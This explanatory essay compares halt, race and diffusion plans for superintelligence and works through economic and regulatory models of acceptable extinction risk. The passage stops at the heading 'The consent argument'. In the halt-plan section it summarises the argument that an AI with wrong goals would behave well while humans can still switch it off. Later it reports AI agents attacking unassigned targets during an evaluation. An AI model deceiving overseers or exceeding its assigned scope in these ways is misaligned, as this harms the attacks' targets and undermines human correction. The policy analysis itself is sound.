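# Value disagreements behind plans for the transition to advanced AI

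## Halt, race and diffusion plans, and how a value differs from a belief

Artificial superintelligence usually means AI that would be substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say they intend to. Over the past few years, researchers, officials and company heads have published plans for handling its arrival, most of which belong to one of three families. A halt plan stops the development of superintelligence worldwide, by enforced agreement, until there is good reason to consider it safe. Under a race plan, one country or alliance builds the most advanced AI first and uses the lead to set terms. Under a diffusion plan, many people and organizations gradually develop and spread AI while society adapts and builds defences.

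Supporters of these plans disagree about facts and forecasts, such as how soon superintelligence could come, how likely it is to kill everyone, and whether a rival government would keep its word. They may also have different values. Two people who agreed on every probability could still choose different plans if one cared more than the other about liberty, for example, or about the people alive now.

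### The halt plan

The best-known case for a halt is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They claim that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, a guide to the positions in these debates, summarizes their reasoning as follows. A system's capability and its goals are independent, so making an AI smarter does not give it the right goals. Developers will get the goal slightly wrong and will be unable to correct the system as it pursues that goal. The gap between the goal they intended and the one the system has will widen with capability until it is fatal. There will be no useful warning, because a capable system with the wrong goals has every reason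 to behave well for as long as humans can still switch it off.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global treaty, which critics often mistake for a call on the United States to stop by itself. In a passage of the book that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Yudkowsky writes that the aim is for enough major powers to say they are willing to stop that no country loses out by stopping.

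MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every other state. Its central rule bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The cap is tight, since DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, took roughly four and five times as much. People could keep using existing AI models, and developers could keep working on narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

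A cap on computation would become less effective if researchers kept finding better algorithms, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. So the draft also forbids research that leads toward superintelligence, and it backs both rules with inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, active disruption of forbidden projects. The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders lift it once alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) has a years-long record of solved problems, experts agree that the methods work, and there is a single, globally monitored project to go ahead with.

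The book and the draft treaty propose similar policies for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of extinction. Scher and colleagues also think that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, but they argue for the treaty on the grounds that even a 10% chance of extinction, roughly what many experts estimate, is unacceptable. They admit that the treaty would give up beneficial AI capabilities, cede the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it.

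### The race plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the early case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which forecasts artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the work of a remote employee, by 2027. In an interview excerpted in Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, he reasons that AI able to do AI research would soon produce superintelligence, which would be decisive in war because its owner could invent a new weapon of mass destruction or disable the enemy's arsenal by hacking. A three-month lead might then decide the outcome. If so, two rivals who had agreed to slow down would each be enormously tempted to break the agreement, and it would be least stable when it mattered most. He wants the United States and its allies to race, win, and only then negotiate. His model is "Atoms for Peace", the American offer of the 1950s to share civilian nuclear technology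 under safeguards.

The US government also describes AI as a race. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, who reasoned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, "So really, every month counts." When the heads of several AI companies came out for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump refused on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

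Sacks's reason does not depend on Aschenbrenner's forecast, because an official can want to stay ahead of China in a technology that matters a lot for trade and defence without expecting superintelligence. Dean Ball, who drafted the Action Plan, fits the race family poorly in one respect. The Cosmos Institute counts him among those who think nobody can predict AI's course with any certainty, and who want society to meet the technology as it comes and respond to specific harms through courts, standards bodies and experiments by individual states. Supporters of diffusion talk in similar terms.

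### The diffusion plan

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, set out the diffusion view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so AI could still have very large effects, but they deny that these can come suddenly. New AI methods have to become products, people have to adopt the products, and organisations have to rebuild themselves around them, and each step limits how fast the effects can arrive. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned the layout around production lines. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

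Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means building up society's capacity to take shocks before they come. They think defences belong downstream, where an attack does its damage. Filtering email and hardening browsers stops AI-written phishing, they argue, while restricting the software that writes the messages does little. They sort their policies into four groups and think that people of any view about AI could accept three of them, which include research funding, incident reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press. The fourth group is contentious and includes open release of models, more competition and several regulators in place of one. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these policies would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and staying ready to change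 course. They reject the opposite policy, keeping powerful AI in few hands, because they expect it to concentrate power and create single points of failure.

This rests on doubts about the extinction argument. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurement settled the question. They think an AI that followed orders literally enough to be deadly would fail simpler tests long before anyone gave it real power. They also regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as an incoherent idea. A diffusion plan for the arrival of superintelligence therefore has to be partly constructed, by considering how the policies they recommend would fare if superintelligence arrived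 anyway.

### Plans that mix the types

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had assigned to them, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after the AI company Hugging Face. (The incident bears on the diffusion view too. The agents misbehaved during an evaluation, which is roughly where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect bad behaviour to surface, but the attacks did not stay inside the test.)

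He proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. He expects even an extra year or two to be very valuable if developers spend it on alignment.

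Amodei's plan to pace AI development shares the halt plan's worry and adopts a weak form of its remedy, but he says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training. The plan also borrows from the race plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and that he backs restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise argues that democracies must lead in AI and should keep their advantage in computing power. Amodei's plan includes some diffusion too, since he counts well-built AI among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

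Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first and that the benefits are great. He believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Critics place him closer to the racers than he places himself. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, interprets Anthropic's strategy as racing to superintelligence to pull other companies toward better safety practices. Amodei denies that he intends to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

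### Empirical cruxes and value cruxes

Calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable" makes two different kinds of claim. The first is about whether the world could enforce a pause, which depends on how governments and companies would behave. The second also depends on what a person wants.

An empirical crux is a disagreement about what is or will be true that, if settled by evidence, would change which plan someone favours. A value crux is a disagreement about what matters, or how much, that would change which plan someone favours even if everyone shared the same beliefs. Both definitions require an effect on the choice of plan because many disagreements make no difference to what people would do. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain and Scher's team argues from a 10% chance, but this very large disagreement is not a crux between them because both want the treaty.

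One disagreement that evidence could settle is whether Chinese companies would keep going at the same speed and take the lead if American companies slowed down. Scher and colleagues assume that they roughly would when they estimate that an American pause, without any agreement, would leave about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from nearly the same gap, six to seven months, but concludes that the United States would lose some of its lead and probably not all of it. It argues that Chinese companies are this close partly because they learn from the outputs of American models, copy efficiency gains that others have already proved, and pick up leaked ideas. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without that help, and a slowdown would give them less to learn from. Someone who favours racing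 only because they fear China would overtake should change plans if this analysis is right, though the question is hard and the estimate is one analyst's.

Whether to delay advanced AI can be a value crux. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists motives that Katja Grace had noticed among people reluctant to slow AI down. One begins from the hope that advanced AI will bring very long and very good lives. A short delay would be fine for future generations, but some people alive today could die just before those benefits arrive. Grace does not endorse this motive and places it among the less altruistic ones. But two people could agree on exactly how much safer a delay would make AI and how many living people would die in the meantime, and still choose opposite plans. No discovery about AI would resolve their disagreement if one cares about the people who exist now and the other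 cares equally about everyone who might ever live.

Many disagreements that sound like clashes of ideals turn out to be about facts. Second Thoughts gives the example of the investor Marc Andreessen, who lists "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology and life. But opponents of AI regulation generally don't expect AI to be a very big deal, while advocates of safety rules expect it to change the world soon, and people with such different expectations would disagree about policy whatever their ideals. The same piece includes two forecasts so far apart that it would be strange if the forecasters agreed on regulation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a 15% chance that by 2030 there will be an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the whole energy output of the sun, and the economist Tyler Cowen guesses that AI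 will add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual American growth.

The claim that "the risk is too high" mixes a belief with a value. Scher and colleagues' version, that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, combines an estimate (10%) with a limit (somewhere below 10%). One can reject either part. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the estimate because they think no such number has any real basis. Someone else might accept the estimate and think the gamble worth taking for what AI could bring.

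Scher and colleagues defend the limit by pointing out that societies already take stringent measures, in nuclear power for instance, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This appeal to consistency has some force, but it persuades only those who think the standard for nuclear plants is right for a technology whose promised benefits are far larger.

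Amodei's position shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone disagrees about the size of a risk or about how much risk to accept. According to Scher and colleagues, he has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and he continues to build AI. His disagreement with MIRI is at least partly factual, because he says that careful builders can make the risk very small and that it is a mistake to think of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. To find out how much risk he or anyone else would accept, we can ask what they would do if the estimate changed. Someone who would support a halt at 30% but not at 10% has a limit somewhere in between, and any remaining disagreement with them is about the estimate.

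Some disagreements are not clearly about either values or beliefs. The Cosmos Institute describes the dispute over regulating AI in advance as one about how to reason when the evidence runs out. One side would take precautions against an irreversible disaster nobody has seen, and the other would trust trial and error. In practice, how people reason affects their positions through the probabilities they end up with, so it is more natural to count this dispute as one about beliefs.

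### Where a ranking comes from

Anyone's ranking of the plans depends on how likely each outcome is under each plan, which is a matter of belief, how much each outcome is worth, which is a matter of value, and a rule for combining the two. The usual rule is expected value, in which each outcome's worth is multiplied by its probability and the plan with the highest sum ranks first. An outcome of worth U with a 10% chance of happening adds 0.1 × U to a plan's total.

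The remaining ingredient is any act that someone rules out whatever its results. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they say it is unclear how to quantify the harm of breaking that principle. A person who treated the principle as absolute would not try. If a ban on AI research breaks it, that person would reject the halt plan without weighing its results. Such prohibitions are values too. So someone can reject a plan without disputing any forecast, either because they place less value on its likely outcomes or because they refuse to do what it requires.

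### The shared forecast

The table below isolates the effect of values by holding beliefs fixed for an imaginary country that must choose among the three plans. **Its numbers are invented**, not estimated from data or expert judgment.

| | Halt plan | Race plan | Diffusion plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until superintelligence is launched | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| Extinction risk | 2% | 15% | 10% |
| Chance of lasting despotism, if humanity survives | 12% | 10% | 3% |
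| Chance that one's own country leads, if humanity survives | 50% | 80% | 50% |

Extinction risk here is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans, and lasting despotism is an oppressive regime that nobody can remove for a very long time. The bottom two rows apply only to futures in which humanity survives. Under the race plan, for example, humanity survives in 85% of futures and one's own country leads in 80% of those, which is 68% overall.

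Supporters of every plan would dispute something in the table. Scher's team believes that its treaty carries less risk of authoritarian rule than the present course does, so it would want a figure lower than 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using such estimates at all. They argue that there is no record of similar past events from which to infer the odds of an AI catastrophe, and no precise model from which to deduce them, so estimates are personal judgments that differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious objection to anyone who claims to know the odds, but it has much less force here, because the table only holds the numbers fixed while the values change. The table cannot show which plan is best in the real world, since someone with other beliefs would fill it in differently. Two other forecasts are tried after the values have been varied.

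The table needs a set of values to start from:

- The impersonal view: possible future people count too, so extinction loses all later generations as well as everyone now alive.
- No preference between countries. It does not matter who leads.
- No delay cost. A good future that begins in twenty years is worth as much as one that begins in three.
- No extra loss from despotism. A future in which humanity survives has a worth of 1, free or unfree.
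- No worth in a future without humans, whatever AI systems might go on to do in it. Extinction scores 0.

Hardly anyone holds exactly these values. The fourth is especially hard to believe, since it makes a permanent tyranny as good as a free society. The values are deliberately simple so that readers can see the effect of adding any one concern. But the impersonal view does fit with giving no weight to delay, because if humanity's future may be very long, seventeen years more or less at its start hardly matter.

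Under these values, only the second row of the table matters, and a plan's score is the chance that humanity survives it. The halt plan scores 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98, which is 0.08 more than the diffusion plan (0.90) and 0.13 more than the race plan (0.85). But the halt plan is also the slowest in the table and the most likely to end in despotism. Any value that gives weight to speed or to avoiding despotism shrinks its lead, and may shrink it enough to change the order.

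## How much extinction risk large benefits could justify

The starting values count only whether humanity survives. Most people who want to build advanced AI also care about its possible benefits, such as wealth and cures for diseases, and some would accept a chance of disaster to get them. Economists have a standard way to work out how much risk such benefits could justify.

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) when a society should keep using AI if it makes people richer but might kill them all. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. Jones says that his risk figures are made up and that he is trying to see which assumptions the answer depends on, not to settle whether to shut AI down.

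### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines an AI that people can run for as long as they like. Each year it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and the AI has a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity's chance of having survived is e^(−δT). To simplify the algebra, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. Survivors then live at the new level of consumption permanently, and death has a value of zero.

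Suppose people are deciding whether to run the AI for one more year. Let u(c) be the utility of a year lived at consumption c, meaning how good that year is for the person living it, and let u′(c) be the utility of one more unit of consumption. The extra danger costs each person δ × u(c) for every future year. The extra growth raises consumption by g × c, which is worth g × c × u′(c) for every future year. Running the AI longer makes sense while the gain exceeds the cost, and the two are equal when

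u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The right side is how much growth the AI provides per unit of danger. Population size and the discount rate (the rate at which later welfare counts for less) cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

Jones puts the left side at about 6 for the average American today. The value of preventing the death of a 40-year-old with about 40 years left is commonly estimated at $10 million, or $250,000 per year of life. That is about six times average annual consumption, which is around $40,000.

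If AI adds 10% growth a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk is 10. That is above the starting value of a year of life, 6, so the AI is worth starting. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, because they have more to lose by dying and get less from each extra dollar. They should stop using the AI when the value of a year reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so they should never start.

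A different figure for average consumption can reverse that second verdict. In a later paper on AI risk, Jones puts it at $56,000, which with the same $10 million would lower the value of a year of life to about 4.5. It would then be worth running the AI briefly even at a 2% yearly risk.

### What risk aversion does

How long to run the AI depends on how quickly the value of a year of life rises with wealth. Jones represents this with one number, gamma, which measures risk aversion, or how fast extra benefit loses value as a person has more of it. He sets the scale so that a year at today's average American consumption has a utility of 6 for any gamma.

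With gamma at 1, utility is 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7, however rich people already are. With gamma at 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. Doubling today's consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and no amount of consumption raises it to 7. Utility is bounded in this way for any gamma above 1.

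Suppose again that growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%. With gamma at 1, the value of a year of life is also 6 + log c, so it reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with about a one in three chance of extinction over that time. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With gamma at 2, the value of a year is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57%. The AI runs for four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With gamma at 3, it runs for 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%.

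So two planners who agree about the technology can be nine-fold apart in how long they would run it.

### A single gamble

Jones's second model is closer to the choice behind the plans than a model in which people can use an AI for a few years and then stop, which describes superintelligence poorly. In the second model, society either adopts the AI permanently or never does, and adopting it carries a one-time risk that everyone dies at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The risk cutoff is the highest extinction risk at which someone with a given set of values would still favour building the technology.

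Jones finds the cutoff by adding up everyone's welfare in each future, discounted over time, and comparing the totals. With gamma at 2, his formula gives 325 units for the future without AI and about 342 for a future with 10% growth. Gambling on AI is then worth it if the chance of success is above 325/342, or 95.1%, so the cutoff is an extinction risk of 4.9%. The table gives his cutoffs for this and other cases. In half of them, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

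| Risk aversion (gamma) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The infinite-consumption columns represent a singularity, in which AI improves technology so fast that consumption immediately becomes infinite. With gamma at 1, a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to reach a singularity. With gamma at 2, the cutoff is 7.1%, only slightly above the figure for ordinary fast growth. At that gamma, a year of unlimited wealth is worth 7 and a year at today's standard of living is worth 6, so unlimited wealth makes a year only a sixth more valuable. People would gain some of that improvement without AI, because they would still get richer, only more slowly. This is the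 paper's strongest argument against risking extinction for wealth alone, since it holds however optimistic one is about growth.

Longer life does not run into this limit. In Jones's model, a person's hundred-and-fiftieth year is worth as much as their fiftieth if they are equally rich in both. Halving the death rate increases discounted future years of life by a third, so a planner who put no value on extra wealth would still accept a 25% risk of extinction to halve the death rate. This is why the cutoffs at gamma 2 and 3 are all a little above 25% when AI halves the death rate.

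### Giving the future more weight

In Jones's model, people who care more about future generations accept less extinction risk, as long as AI brings only wealth. When he lowers the discount rate, the highest acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at gamma 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% at gamma 3. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, so does this cutoff, because the planner is risking an endless future for a finite improvement.

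If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoffs rise to 91% or more at every gamma. This is because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and with little discounting the additional people count almost fully. At the rates he chooses, the future with AI contains about eleven times as many discounted years of life as the future without it. A one-in-eleven chance of the future with AI is then as good as the certainty of the future without it, which means accepting an extinction risk of about 91%.

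Jones argues that the result does not depend on endless population growth. In his second example, the same number of people are born every year and there is no discounting. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. That is still very high, but much lower than 91%, so the most extreme figure does depend on population growth.

Both examples also depend on the choice being now or never. If a society could wait twenty years and then adopt the same AI at a lower risk, nearly all future people would still get the long lives. Someone who counts future people as much as people alive today would then have a strong reason to wait.

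### Two planners with the same forecast

Suppose two planners agree that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, that it will otherwise bring 10% growth a year, and that it will not change how long people live. The first has a gamma close to 1, accepts an extinction risk of up to 35%, and builds the AI. The second has a gamma of 2, accepts a risk of up to 4.9%, and does not build it, because they score the future without AI at 325 and the gamble at 0.9 × 342, or about 308. Since the planners agree on what AI would do and differ only in gamma, their disagreement is a value crux.

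But if both come to believe that AI will halve the death rate, their cutoffs become 57.2% and 29.0%, and both build it at a 10% risk. Their values still differ, but the difference would only change the decision at a risk between the two cutoffs, such as 40%. So whether gamma is a crux depends on how much people expect AI to lower the death rate.

Gamma and the discount rate are the value judgments in these models. How fast AI would make the economy grow, how likely it is to kill everyone and whether it would lengthen lives are empirical beliefs, and poorly supported ones. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider scenarios from human extinction to the end of scarcity and stress how uncertain their probabilities are. Jones adds that beliefs about growth and danger are linked, because the AI most able to transform living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous.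 Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched because AI will be an ordinary technology should therefore also doubt the 10% growth.

Some of the inputs mix facts with value judgements. The figure of 6 for a year of life starts from a fact about how much money people accept for small risks of death, but using it to weigh human extinction is a value judgement. Gamma is also partly factual, since one can study how people behave towards risk. Jones prefers a gamma above 1, in line with much of economics, and he finds it unappealing that a gamma of 1 or less would justify accepting any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite wealth. That seems reasonable to me as a test of a value, but it means his results are cautious partly because of a judgement about which results are acceptable.

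The ceiling on utility may also not be fixed. Philip Trammell has pointed out that a person with infinite wealth today could live better than someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago, because there are now more things to buy. If AI keeps inventing new kinds of goods, the ceiling could keep rising, and the cutoffs at gamma 2 and 3 would be too low.

### One risk shared by everyone

In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, because each individual has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people feel these are not equivalent, and that accounting for the difference could lower the cutoffs for acceptable risk.

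There is a good reason for the feeling. Population in his second model grows at a fixed rate from its starting level, so losing a tenth of people now means having a tenth fewer forever. Real populations can recover. If 800 million people died and numbers returned to normal within two centuries, most later generations would lose little, while extinction would prevent all of them from existing. Someone who counts future people should therefore think a 10% risk of extinction much worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. This reason doesn't apply to someone who counts only people alive today, who would have to work out a cutoff from their remaining years of life.

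The models also have a single planner choose for everyone as though all would gain equally, but poorer people have more to gain from growth. With gamma at 2, a person living on half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption, compared with 6 times for the average American. In the first model, an AI that brought 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk would be worth starting for the poorer person but not for the average American.

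In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones says that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Competition could push them to take even more. Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft with two theoretical models, finds that teams racing to build powerful AI may invest less in safety than a single planner would, though a leader far enough ahead may be able to invest in the best level of safety and still win. These results depend on the models' assumptions, but they give some reason to expect that developers will run more risk than Jones's cutoffs allow, even if they share his planner's values. Changing gamma also doesn't answer the separate objection that it may be wrong to expose other people to such a gamble without their consent.

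### What waiting adds

A halt plan accepts a delay in the hope that the danger will fall. Jones leaves that option out of his models, though he says it may be best to wait until the risk can go no lower. Tom Houlden's post for the effective altruism community, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024), adds the option to Jones's first model in three steps.

First, Houlden lets the economy grow by 2% a year when the AI is off. Turning it off no longer means stagnation, so the case for running it weakens. With 10% growth under AI, a 1% yearly risk and gamma close to 1, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. With gamma at 2 or 3, the planner never turns the AI on. Ordinary growth matters much less when AI brings 30% growth.

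Houlden next considers a six-month pause during which safety research cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming 30% growth under AI. The pause improves welfare only when gamma is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut. In the best case, it adds 3.27% to the discounted value of the future. When it lowers welfare, it subtracts about 0.4%, because people wait longer for the benefits.

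Finally, Houlden lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original results, the planner paused for 5 and 13 years in some cases with low gamma, which cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6% and 0.27% respectively, and did not pause at higher gammas. But in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had found a locally best pause when a better one existed. The corrected code gives pauses above zero in two more cases, apparently gamma 2 and gamma 3.

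Oddly, the original result seemed to show that planners who were more afraid of the gamble had no use for a pause that would make it safer. After the correction, a long enough pause can be worthwhile for them too, provided that the risk falls with time. Houlden warns against taking the numbers literally and says a pause without investment in safety would be unlikely to reduce the risk at all.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that someone will build AI, and counts only the interests of people alive now, with gamma at 2. In its baseline case, the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1%, and spending could remove up to half of that risk. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP a year, and the average over a wide range of assumptions is above 8%. Spending little or nothing is right only if the risk is low and money does little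 to reduce it. So a planner with a high cutoff should not accept every risk below it, since making the AI safer first may be well worth the cost.

The same trade-off between risk and delay applies to the three plans. The table below combines Jones's values with the launch dates and extinction risks from the shared forecast. Consumption grows by 2% a year until launch and by 10% afterwards, and all the extinction risk falls at launch. Never building superintelligence scores 100 in each row. Jones did not make this comparison, and it leaves out despotism and which country leads.

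| Risk aversion and lifespan | Halt plan | Diffusion plan | Race plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma 1, lifespans unchanged | 136 | 134 | 131 |
| Gamma 2, lifespans unchanged | 101 | 95 | 90 |
| Gamma 1, death rate halved | 193 | 196 | 199 |
| Gamma 2, death rate halved | 124 | 121 | 118 |

If AI leaves lifespans unchanged, the halt plan ranks first whether gamma is 1 or 2. With gamma at 1, the planner prefers any of the three plans to never building superintelligence, but would still rather wait for a safer version. With gamma at 2, the race and diffusion plans are worse than never building it.

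The race plan comes first only when gamma is 1 and AI halves the death rate. Each year of delay is then a large loss, because life after launch is both longer and much richer, so the race plan's 15% risk becomes worth taking. But the plan's lead is small, and the diffusion plan would come first if the risk under the race plan were 17%.

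## Risk limits and consent when everyone is exposed

Jones's planner will accept more danger if the reward is large enough. Many people reject that trade when the danger falls on others, because they think no benefit justifies imposing more than a certain level of risk on another person. Few people would let a company run a plant with a one in ten chance of killing everyone in the town beside it, even if the plant would make the residents rich if they survived. Someone who thinks about superintelligence this way would reject a 10% chance of extinction however much growth came with it.

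### How regulators set limits

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts hazards into three bands by a person's yearly chance of dying. If an industrial site gives someone living nearby more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, HSE considers the risk unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. For workers the limit is 1 in 1,000. Below 1 in a million, HSE considers the risk broadly acceptable and normally asks for nothing more. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until a further cut would cost grossly more than it was worth.

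HSE also regards the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if such an accident is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years.

HSE allows workers ten times the risk it allows neighbours, which fits a common feeling that risks are more acceptable when people choose them. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure the difference. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with benefits for activities people choose, such as skiing and hunting, and for risks they can hardly avoid, such as those from electric power. For similar benefits, people accepted roughly 1,000 times more risk when they had chosen it.

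Starr's method assumes that people accept whatever risks they currently live with. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, who thought most current risks were too high. Chosen risks also tend to be familiar and to kill few people at a time, so choice may not explain all of the factor of 1,000. The factor is therefore unreliable, but extinction by AI would be hard to accept on all of these grounds. The risk is unfamiliar, most people have no say in it, nobody can move away from it, and it would kill everyone at once.

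### Russell's limit and Aaronson's Faust parameter

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, reasons that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The columnist Tanit Koch adds that Russell would require developers to show, before releasing a product, that the risk of losing control of it was below the limit.

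Russell's estimates of how far AI exceeds his limit vary from 100,000 times to the "factor of 10 to 50 million" in Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). They vary partly because his limit is yearly, while the 10% to 25% risk he quotes from company heads has no stated period. Spread over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year, a million times the looser end of his limit.

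With a gap that wide, many arguments about the odds don't matter. Growiec and Prettner report that forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 points. AI's share is roughly 1 in 2,500 a year, four times HSE's limit for the public. They also list AI researcher Yann LeCun, who dismisses the danger, at below 0.01%. Even 0.01% by 2100 is about 1 in 740,000 a year, which comfortably meets HSE's limit but is still over a hundred times Russell's.

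Russell's step from meltdown to extinction treats extinction as only 10 to 100 times worse, which seems low for an event that would kill eight billion people. Tightening HSE's rule for large accidents in proportion to the number of deaths would give a limit for extinction of about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE never meant the rule to stretch that far, and this limit is thousands of times smaller than the 1 in 100 million that Koch compares to an asteroid. So "regulate AI like other dangerous technologies" could mean a limit anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 800 billion. The asteroid comparison probably supports Russell's figure better than the meltdown does, because it rests on the idea that AI should not add much to a danger people already live with.

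The computer scientist Scott Aaronson names a far higher number in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He says his "Faust parameter", the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept "in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions", might be as high as 2%. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. He separately puts the chance that the AI race will play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. In *On being wrong about AI*, he jokes that he got this estimate by taking the geometric mean of the 50% his worried friends would find sane and the 0.1% his other friends would. New evidence could change that estimate without changing how much risk he would accept.

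One person could accept both figures, because Russell's concerns the risk governments should let companies impose on everyone, while Aaronson's concerns a trade he would make himself. A climber can accept a one in a hundred chance of dying on a mountain and still object to a much smaller risk from a factory upwind. But nobody can take Aaronson's gamble alone, because the catastrophe he is willing to risk would happen to everyone else too.

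### The consent argument

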